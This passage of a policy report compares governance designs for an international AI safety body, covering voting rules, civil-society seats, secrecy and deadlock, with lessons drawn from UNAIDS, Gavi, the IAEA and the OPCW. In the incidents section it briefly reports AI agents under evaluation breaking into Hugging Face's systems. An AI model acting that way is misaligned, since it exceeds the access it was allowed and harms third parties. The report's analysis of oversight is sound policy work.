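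The voting rule favours the experts because their wording stands unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 of 40 governments, vote to change it. Fourteen governments could block changes to a passage that the other 26 disliked. A government that lost such a vote could still add a footnote recording its dissent.

The two advisory councils could add footnotes too, but only if their members agreed unanimously. If each of a council's 15 members independently had a 90% chance of supporting a footnote, all 15 would agree only 21% of the time. A two-thirds majority would support it more than 99% of the time. The councils would have most of their influence earlier, by meeting the experts at least three times a year and commenting on working drafts.

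A safety body could apply the same principle to models, although Morse and colleagues did not suggest this. An expert committee would recommend halting or approving a model, and its recommendation would take effect unless 27 governments overruled it, so 14 would be enough to uphold it. The council of states would meet only three times a year, so many recommendations would take effect long before it could review them.

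UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on HIV, includes civil society on its governing body, the Programme Coordinating Board (PCB). The board has 22 voting member states, plus five NGOs and eleven sponsoring agencies that take part without voting. The NGOs choose who fills their places through a call for nominations, described in the UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation's *Terms of Reference NGO Delegation* (2024), and the board formally approves the choice.

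If consensus fails, a simple majority of the states voting can pass a motion. The quorum is 15, so at a poorly attended meeting eight states could pass one, and the five NGOs could not block it.

They still have more influence than ordinary observers. The NGO delegation can propose decisions for the board to consider, whereas an observer needs a member or participant to do so. UNAIDS's *Modus Operandi of the Programme Coordinating Board* (2020) also gives the delegation a place on the five-part bureau that prepares the agenda, alongside the three state officers and the chair of the sponsoring agencies. UNAIDS pays for one representative of each NGO to attend. The place on the bureau is probably the most valuable of these rights for a delegation without a vote, because it lets the delegation raise a subject before governments have settled their positions.

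It is hard to say how much the delegation has achieved. The Global Review Panel (2017), which examined the programme's governance, suggested that the forum "may be underutilized". In October 2026 the UNAIDS board rejected the UN Secretary-General's proposal to close the programme by the end of the year and chose to turn it into a smaller hub. In *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation*, Cullinan (2026) reports that the executive director thanked civil society and activists for fighting for the programme, along with donors and the countries it serves. But governments cast the votes, and they may have wanted to save the programme anyway.

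The transition plan is better evidence of the delegation's standing. The board told the executive director to set up a task team with two community representatives, and let the NGO delegation nominate them.

The best argument for a board of states is that only governments can pass the laws and order the inspections a safety body would rely on. Such a board also avoids the question of whom a charity represents, and leaves the advisers free to criticise decisions they did not vote for. Rich countries might still object. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, when the UN negotiated its scientific panel, developing countries wanted governments to have some link to its work, while the Global North firmly opposed any channel for government influence. That objection makes sense for a body that only reports on the science, but a body that can stop a training run has to answer to governments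 in some way.

### A broad assembly above a small executive

In this design, a large assembly would write the mandate, set the danger thresholds and elect a small executive, which would apply the thresholds to particular models.

| Who fills the seat | Votes in the assembly | Votes in the executive |
|---|---|---|
| Host states | 10 | 3 |
| Other states | 30 | 3 |
| Civil society | 12 | 1 |
| Affected communities | 8 | 0 |
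| Unaffiliated experts | 0 | 2 |
| AI companies | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **60** | **9** |

The assembly would need a two-thirds vote, or 40 of 60, to pass a motion. The 40 governments could pass one on their own only if they all agreed. The 20 civil-society and community members could block one if a single government joined them.

The executive would decide by a simple majority of five. With nine members voting, there can be no tie, so the default would matter only when someone was absent or the deadline passed without a vote. The three host states would need two more votes either to approve a model or to prevent a halt.

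Versions of both tiers already exist. The Global Fund's Partnership Forum and the UN's Global Dialogue bring together a similar range of people, but neither can make binding decisions. CEPI, the vaccine-development coalition, has a more formal structure. Its articles of association (2023) let a council of its investors elect four of the 12 board members, three for governments or international organisations and one for non-profit investors. The board elects the other eight, who are independent. This protects the board from CEPI's funders, but an AI assembly would have little control over an executive that chose two-thirds of its members, so the assembly should elect all nine executive members.

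Founders would also have to guarantee civil society a seat on the executive committee. In June 2012 Gavi's board allocated eight additional seats on its Executive Committee. Gavi's *Amendments to Statutes and By-Laws* (2012) gave WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank two seats between them, and the Gates Foundation, developing countries and donor countries one each. The other three went to unaffiliated members. Civil society and the vaccine makers got none, though both had votes on the full board.

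In the AI version, the 12 civil-society members of the assembly would elect one of themselves to the executive, along with an alternate. Both would have to accept confidentiality rules, but could report secret information to their constituency once it was no longer dangerous. Companies would have the right to be heard by the assembly and the executive, and would have to give the executive any evidence it requested.

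The strongest argument for this design is that it gives many people a say without delaying urgent decisions. Constituencies could take weeks to consult on thresholds, because those debates are general and mostly public. A group of nine, which can meet at a day's notice, would handle individual cases, some of which are secret. Rivers suggested a two-tier structure for the Global Fund in 2014 for similar reasons, but the fund has never tried it, so its record provides no direct evidence that the structure works.

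### Who could fill an affected-community seat?

Three of these designs reserve at least one seat for affected communities, although a general-purpose AI model could affect almost anyone. The founders could fill these seats with elected delegates, members of citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, or representatives of trade unions or of groups that AI has already harmed.

ICANN's experience with a worldwide election is discouraging. In 2000, internet users elected five of its directors online. About 34,000 people voted, roughly one in every 10,000 people then online, and ICANN gave up direct elections two years later. Letting organisations nominate candidates is more practical. The UNAIDS delegation recruits through a call for nominations, and its members have come from groups as specific as the Indian Drug Users Forum. A delegate chosen this way represents the organisations that took part and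 would have a weak claim to speak for everyone else.

Unions have a stronger mandate than most charities because their members elect their leaders. They also already help to govern the International Labour Organization. The International Trade Union Confederation counts about 190 million workers in its affiliates, or roughly one in 20 of the world's labour force. Unions would be credible on jobs and workplace surveillance, but they have no special standing on whether a model could help someone build a weapon. They also can't easily speak for people who are too young to work or have no formal job.

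A citizens' assembly chosen by lot avoids the problem of organisations that mainly represent themselves, but it is still a small sample. If organisers drew 100 people at random from the whole world, a group that made up 1% of humanity would have a 37% chance of having nobody there. Organisers can correct for this with quotas, but then they decide which groups count. The larger difficulty is that 100 people are too many for a board. They could answer a broad question, such as how much risk is acceptable in return for faster medical research, and send two or three members to the safety body's assembly for a year, with staff to brief them.

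Groups that AI has already harmed come closest to the Global Fund's original idea, because an outsider can check whether someone belongs. They might include people defrauded with a cloned voice or wrongly arrested after a faulty facial-recognition match. Unlike most experts, they know how institutions treat people who complain. But they may care more about compensation than about the next training run.

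If there is only one community seat, the most credible choice is probably a delegate from an organised group of people harmed by AI, with an alternate chosen by a citizens' assembly. The delegate would bring experience and an organisation to consult, and the alternate would owe nothing to a funder. In the 60-seat assembly, four of the eight community seats could go to people chosen by lot, two to unions and two to harmed groups.

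A safety body would need a replacement ready for whoever fills the seat, because it could decide several cases while the seat was empty. In November 2022 the Indian Drug Users Forum announced that it could not continue on the NGO delegation to the UNAIDS board. UNAIDS's *Composition of the PCB NGO Delegation* (2023) records that there was too little time to recruit a successor before the December board meeting, so the board approved a delegation with a vacancy, and recruitment began early the next year.

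### Which design suits which function?

| Function | Best-suited design | What happens if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds | The assembly in the two-tier design | The threshold tightens at a set rate |
| Approve models above the threshold | The executive in the two-tier design | The model waits for a fixed period, then proceeds |
| Respond to incidents | The chief executive, then the executive | An emergency order lapses after a few days |
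| Share benefits | The mixed board | No new money or access |

Thresholds need wide agreement because they express how much risk people will accept. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals that would start regulating models at training runs of anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference that technical knowledge alone won't resolve.

Thresholds also go out of date. If an assembly deadlocks, the old threshold stays in force but covers less and less as developers learn to do more with the same computing power. Ho and colleagues cited estimates in 2023 that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations one year would need about 3 × 10²⁴ the next, and would fall below an unchanged threshold. Some proposals would review the threshold once a year, and others every couple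 of months. An assembly could instead set a rate at which the threshold falls automatically, and vote only to depart from that rate. Deadlock would then favour caution, because the threshold would keep falling.

If host states refused to join an assembly that could outvote them, the assembly could vote on thresholds in two groups, as in the first design. That would make agreement harder, but the veto would apply to a rule that governments negotiate in advance rather than to each model.

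The executive is well suited to handling approvals because they involve secrets and deadlines. A fixed waiting period prevents the developer from starting early without the executive's consent and the executive from stalling by failing to meet. For models in the highest danger category, the assembly could require a yes vote before training begins. Scholefield and colleagues would instead give the power to pause development to an international network of AI safety institutes. Those institutes have the technical staff to examine a model, so the executive could adopt their findings by default and hear appeals from developers, governments or civil society.

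Incidents leave even less time. After AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that a real system had combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, and warned that a local failure could spread across borders. A board of 20 or 27 people could not respond within hours. The chief executive would need the power to issue a warning or order a temporary shutdown, which would lapse unless five of the nine executive members confirmed it within a few days. A permanent office could support this work. *International AI Institutions* describes a proposed Global AI Observatory that would keep a standard database of incidents and a register of the most important AI systems.

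The experience of Gavi and the Global Fund applies most directly to sharing the benefits of AI. Companies would be suppliers, as vaccine makers are at Gavi, and civil-society groups would help people use the technology. A mixed board could seat both, with the same rule that members withdraw from decisions that affect their income. If the board of a health fund or an AI fund cannot agree, spending nothing is a reasonable default, although delay still harms the people who are waiting.

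The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* lists a global fund for AI among its ideas for common benefits, and separately discusses whether to create an international AI agency. Keeping the fund and the agency apart would make it harder for a government to trade its vote on a model for a grant. But shared benefits can also persuade countries to accept limits, and the IAEA both shares benefits and checks limits. An AI body could do the same with a separate board for each task. Countries would have to join the safety rules to get access to the technology, but the people approving models would not hand out the money.

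## How would each design fail, and what would prevent it?

The two-group board can deadlock, and the mixed board depends on who picks its experts. The board of states needs its expert committee to agree, and the small executive needs a danger threshold that suits the model it is assessing. Safeguards exist for most of these failures, but they have drawbacks, and none of them helps if a leading AI power refuses to take part.

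### An invented case

Suppose that on 1 March a developer reports that its newest model has crossed a danger threshold the body agreed on a year earlier. In the developer's own tests, the model guided untrained people through some of the laboratory steps towards a biological weapon. The developer thinks its safeguards are adequate and wants to use the model to help build the next one. It can circulate a 40-page summary but not the test transcripts, which would help any reader repeat the work.

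The same rules apply under every design. The developer must wait 60 days, until 30 April. The body can vote to halt the model or to extend the wait to 90 days, until 30 May. If it does neither, the developer may go ahead. Roughly two in five host governments, including the developer's own, oppose a halt, and every other voter supports one.

| Design | Who reads the transcripts | What a halt needs | Result |
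|---|---|---|---|
| Two voting groups | 20 members | Seven votes in each group of ten | 16 to 4, but the halt fails |
| Mixed board | 25 members, after the two companies withdraw | 17 votes | 23 to 2, and the halt passes |
| States with advisory councils | 15 to 20 experts | A recommendation that 27 of 40 governments don't overrule | The halt stands |
| Assembly and executive | Nine executive members | Five votes | 8 to 1, and the halt passes |

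The first two boards would each need a special meeting, probably around day 45, so that members had time to consult their constituencies on the summary. The two-group board would then fail to act even though 16 of its 20 members wanted a halt, and the model would go ahead on 30 April.

The mixed board survives that disagreement but could fail over a different one. Nine votes block a halt, so if seven of its nine unaffiliated experts thought the tests too weak to prove anything, they and the two opposed host governments would block it. The experts might be right, but some of them would probably have worked for developers, and all of them would need security clearance to read the transcripts. If national governments issued the clearances, a government could remove an awkward expert by refusing one.

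The board of states depends on its expert committee to produce a recommendation. Morse and colleagues wanted their panel's experts to write reports by consensus. If a safety body kept that rule, one holdout could prevent a recommendation. Even if each of 18 experts independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, all of them would agree only 40% of the time. Without a recommendation, the governments would have to act themselves, and a council that meets three times a year has a session inside a given 60-day window only about half the time. A two-thirds vote among the experts would remove most of this risk, but the civil-society council would still have to comment on the summary without knowing what was in the transcripts.

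The executive is the fastest of the four. Its members could read the transcripts in a secure room in the first week of March and vote by the end of the month. Its weak point is the wording of the threshold, which the assembly wrote before anyone had seen this model. If the threshold covers models that help a novice "make a weapon", the developer's lawyers will argue that this one helped only with some of the steps. Five people would decide whether the threshold was met, and the assembly would later hear an outline of their reasons.

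A board that met twice a year, as the health funds' boards ordinarily do, would usually miss the case. If papers had to go out three weeks before a meeting, the board could consider the case only at a scheduled meeting between day 21 and the deadline. The chance of one falling in that window is 21% for a 60-day wait and 38% for a 90-day one. Otherwise the developer would go ahead by default unless the members called a special meeting or voted by email, though nobody should email the transcripts.

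### How inspection bodies handle urgent votes and secrets

Two intergovernmental organisations, the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), already make urgent decisions based on secret evidence. The OPCW checks that countries comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The IAEA's board can move quickly because it sets its own meeting dates and decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting. Its statute, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), sets the quorum at two-thirds, or 24 of the 35 members, so 13 votes can be enough to pass a decision. According to the IAEA (2026), the board held a special session on 2 March 2026, two days after US and Israeli strikes on Iran began. Under the 1960s safeguards rules in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*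 (2026), only the board, not inspectors, can ask a country to stop building or operating a nuclear plant, and it must do so by an explicit decision.

The OPCW has a stronger rule for emergencies. Any member country can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all Executive Council members vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither of the two countries may vote. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and an absent member in effect supports the inspection.

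An AI body could use the same rule for extensions. In the invented case, 15 of the two-group board's 20 members would have to refuse the extra 30 days, and only four oppose a halt. Barring the developer's own government from the vote on the halt would have a larger effect. Six of the host group's nine remaining voters would be in favour, which is two-thirds, so the halt would pass. But such a government might then refuse to join.

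The OPCW's rule is untested because no country has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Countries have asked for ad hoc missions instead, for example in Syria and the United Kingdom. The secretariat cannot open an investigation itself, as its head reminded the council (OPCW, 2025), so even a 12-hour procedure cannot start until one government accuses another. In an AI body, the chief executive or a few board members should be able to open a case without waiting for the developer to report itself.

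An AI body would also need to have its secure reading room, its evaluators' access to developers' systems and its members' clearances in place before a case began. Preparations for OPCW inspections were incomplete in May 2025, when 51 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members had not told the organisation where its inspectors should enter their countries.

The IAEA and the OPCW both restrict what their staff can share. The IAEA may give its board specific findings about a country only to the extent its safeguards work requires. To publish more than a summary list, it needs a board decision and the consent of the countries concerned. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors collect the minimum they need, and staff sign secrecy agreements covering their employment and the five years after it. The OPCW also gives a country 30 days' notice before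 clearing an employee to see confidential information about it. In the invented case, that notice alone would take up half of the 60 days.

### Deadlock

Deadlock is most likely when members vote in blocs. A board can anticipate deadlock if the same members vote together on unrelated matters, such as budgets and appointments, or if the board keeps using every extension its rules allow.

The usual safeguard is a deadline with a set default. Every member country has a vote in the OPCW's conference. According to the OPCW, if members can't reach consensus, the chair defers the question for 24 hours and tries to find agreement, after which two-thirds of those voting can decide. A 24-hour pause would fit easily into a 60-day wait.

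But forcing a vote can weaken a decision. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted to have its secretariat identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. Orakhelashvili (2020) reports that Russia called the decision illegitimate, partly because only 82 of the 193 members had voted for it. The vote met the two-thirds rule because many countries abstained or stayed away, but the small number of yes votes gave Russia an argument for ignoring the result. Deadlines also reward delay, because a member who likes the default has no reason to compromise.

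### Decisions made before the meeting

Staff would write the board papers, and only governments with their own AI safety institutes could check them properly. Other members would vote largely on the information staff gave them. The Global Fund has a milder version of this problem, and the July 2026 paper on its governance lists unequal access to information among the board's concerns. Likely signs of this failure are board papers that offer only one option and a board that repeatedly approves them unchanged.

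In the invented case, the staff could send members two worked-out options by day 20, with the best argument against the one the staff preferred. After the vote, the body could publish its reasons and any dissent with the dangerous details removed, as competition authorities do with business secrets. This would take staff time when the staff have the least to spare. Careless wording could also reveal part of the evidence, and a developer that lost could quote the reasons in court.

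An inspector general who reports to the board rather than the chief executive could check whether the staff had left anything out. The Global Fund's inspector general has a good record of finding problems, including those behind the 2011 crisis. Chang, Rusu and Kohler quote a description of the office as the fund's only risk safeguard that had "worked as designed".

The Global Fund's Office of the Inspector General is also expensive and slow, by its own figures in the fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). It had 52 full-time staff and spent $11.8 million from its regular budget. A typical audit took 29 weeks. A new type of rapid review took eight weeks, which would fit into a 60-day wait with four days to spare, but it offers only limited assurance. Investigation reports took an average of 33 months to draft. Over three years, the fund's staff completed on time only 20% of the actions they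 had agreed with the inspector general, against a target of 60%. An AI body's inspector general would therefore be more useful for reviewing how the body handled its last case than for helping to decide the current one.

### Token seats

A member without staff, early access to board papers or any say over the agenda can attend every meeting without influencing a decision. Outside evaluators could detect this by counting how often a delegation's proposals reach the agenda and how often drafts change after the delegation objects. These counts would be crude, and delegations might inflate them with trivial amendments. A guaranteed seat on the committee that sets the agenda, like the one NGOs have at UNAIDS, would do more to prevent the problem. The chair would lose some control over the agenda, and the delegation would have to provide someone to do the committee's work.

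Outside evaluation has a poor record of changing boards. Reviewers of the Global Fund have complained about overloaded meetings for more than a decade. By 2026 the fund's annual risk report had concluded that "incremental adjustments will not be sufficient", but the paper that quoted this to the board in July proposed mostly incremental adjustments. An AI body could require its board to publicly accept or reject each of an evaluation's recommendations within six months. That would make evaluations harder to ignore, though board members would have more reason to lobby the evaluators.

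### NGOs that depend on someone's money

Groups that study frontier models often need model access, free computing power or grants, all of which developers can supply. If a delegation comments on other issues but never on its funder's products, its independence may be compromised, even if nobody asked it to keep quiet.

Member states' regular dues could fund a neutral pool that pays for each delegation's staff and travel. The amounts would be fixed for several years, and no developer or single donor would be involved in setting them. Two analysts for each of three delegations, at an assumed $200,000 a year per analyst, would cost $1.2 million a year, about a tenth of what the Global Fund spent on its inspector general in 2025. A fixed share of dues would be safer than the Global Fund's arrangement, in which the delegations' money comes under pressure whenever the operating budget does.

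The pool would solve only part of the problem, because a delegation that depends on the body for money has a reason not to criticise it. Recusal could deal with ties to companies. For example, a member whose organisation received more than a tenth of its income from a developer could sit out decisions about that developer's models. In a small field, this might exclude some of the people who understand the models best.

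### Companies that control the evidence

In the hypothetical case, the body knows only what the developer chose to test and report. Warning signs include the developer sending its conclusions without the logs, or changing its tests shortly before announcing a result. Recusing the developer from the vote does little to help, because the other members still rely on the evidence it supplied.

A better safeguard could be modeled on the IAEA's rules. Countries must keep accounting and operating records for at least two years and report any suspected loss of nuclear material without delay, according to the NPT Briefing Book. The agency also reviews a plant's design as early as possible. The AI equivalent would be to make developers keep their test logs and to have outside evaluators repeat the most important tests, in this case by about day 20.

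Developers would have to trust the evaluators with trade secrets, and evaluators sometimes go on to work for a rival. The comparison with nuclear inspection is also limited, because inspectors can weigh uranium, but a developer could run a copy of a model on computers that no inspector knows about. *International AI Institutions* cites researchers who made a similar point about science panels, that climate scientists have plenty of data while people who study digital technologies often can't get it.

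### A major state that withholds money or leaves

The United States obtained changes at Gavi by withholding $600 million, and an AI body that relied on a few rich governments would be open to the same pressure. Warning signs would include late payments and governments announcing conditions to the press before raising them with the board.

Founders could allocate board seats on criteria other than funding. The IAEA gives at least ten board seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, regardless of how much they pay. According to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page, its seats depend on geography, the importance of a country's chemical industry, and political and security interests. Both organisations suspend the vote of a member that falls two years behind on its dues. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a country can't buy a seat or keep voting indefinitely without paying.

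Governments may give less if money brings them no extra influence. The body could cap any one member's dues at, say, 20% of the budget and keep a reserve of the same size to cover a year without that member's dues. Under the cap, smaller countries would have to pay more. The reserve also would not replace the member's cooperation, which matters more than its money if the member is home to a leading developer.

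### Leaks

The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. Suppose, for illustration, that each reader of the transcripts independently has a 1% chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is then 9% for the nine-member executive, 18% for the two-group board and 22% for the mixed board after the companies withdraw. If the two-group board's 20 alternates also read them, its chance rises to 33%. Press reports describing confidential drafts before a vote would be an early sign of this problem.

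Leaks can also give a government an excuse to stop cooperating. Iran has complained to the IAEA that leaks of confidential information over two decades were a "critical challenge" to their cooperation. Iran has its own reasons for discrediting the agency, but other countries care about secrecy too. When the IAEA sought wider inspection powers in the 1990s, its board wanted strict confidentiality rules to go with them, according to an IAEA report to member states.

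The body could clear a few members from each group to read everything and give the other members a summary. It could sort documents by the criteria in the OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008), which are how much damage disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give someone. A cleared civil-society member could ask their constituency in advance what kind of finding would justify a halt, then use the answer to judge evidence the constituency would never see.

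But whoever vets the members gains power over the board. It would be safer for the body to clear its own members and let governments object in writing but not veto anyone. Member states would also need laws that punish leaks, because a charity's delegate doesn't answer to a government that could discipline them. The uncleared members would still be voting partly on trust.

### Speaking for people who never chose the board

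A board with civil-society and community seats may start to claim it speaks for humanity, although very few people will have helped choose its members. The claim is weakest when only a handful of organisations take part in a constituency's elections, or when the same few people rotate through the seats.

The body could publish, beside each member's name, how many organisations or people took part in the choice and where they came from. Critics could use low numbers against it. It should publish only totals, because naming participants could endanger activists in countries that punish them. A citizens' assembly would broaden the board's advice, but it would take months, too long for a 60-day case. The easiest safeguard is for the board to describe its authority accurately, as powers that governments gave it, exercised with advice and some votes from outside government.

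### What no board design can fix

Different voting rules on the IAEA's board would not have let its inspectors back into Iran. The agency has trained inspectors, a legal mandate and a board that can meet at short notice, but in February 2026 it stopped all verification work on the ground there, as the board heard in June. A resolution before the board that month noted that the agency had been unable to verify Iran's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year. According to the IAEA, Iran had replied in February that the attacks on it made the normal application of safeguards legally untenable.

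The OPCW had a similar experience with Syria, which joined the convention in 2013. By 2016 Syria's declared chemical weapons programme appeared to be gone, but investigators later established that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, reports that other countries tried and failed for a decade to make Syria comply. A breakthrough came in 2025, after a new Syrian government promised full cooperation.

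A safety body would face the same difficulty with the United States or China, on a larger scale. If either stayed out, the board would never review that country's most capable models. Other governments could still restrict chip sales or access to their markets, but the body itself could not. The founders could offer each country a veto to persuade it to join, but that would let it block reviews of the models the body most needed to examine.

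The board also couldn't solve several other problems. It couldn't recall a model once the developer had published its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or someone had stolen them. It couldn't open a case about a model that a developer had hidden from it. And if the available tests couldn't show whether a model was dangerous, the board couldn't find out by adding members or improving its procedures.

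An international body can still be useful when a country refuses to cooperate. The OPCW could not force Syria to comply, but its investigations established what Syria had done. An AI body could likewise publish what it knew about a developer that shut it out, and each government could then decide whether to let that developer's models into its market.
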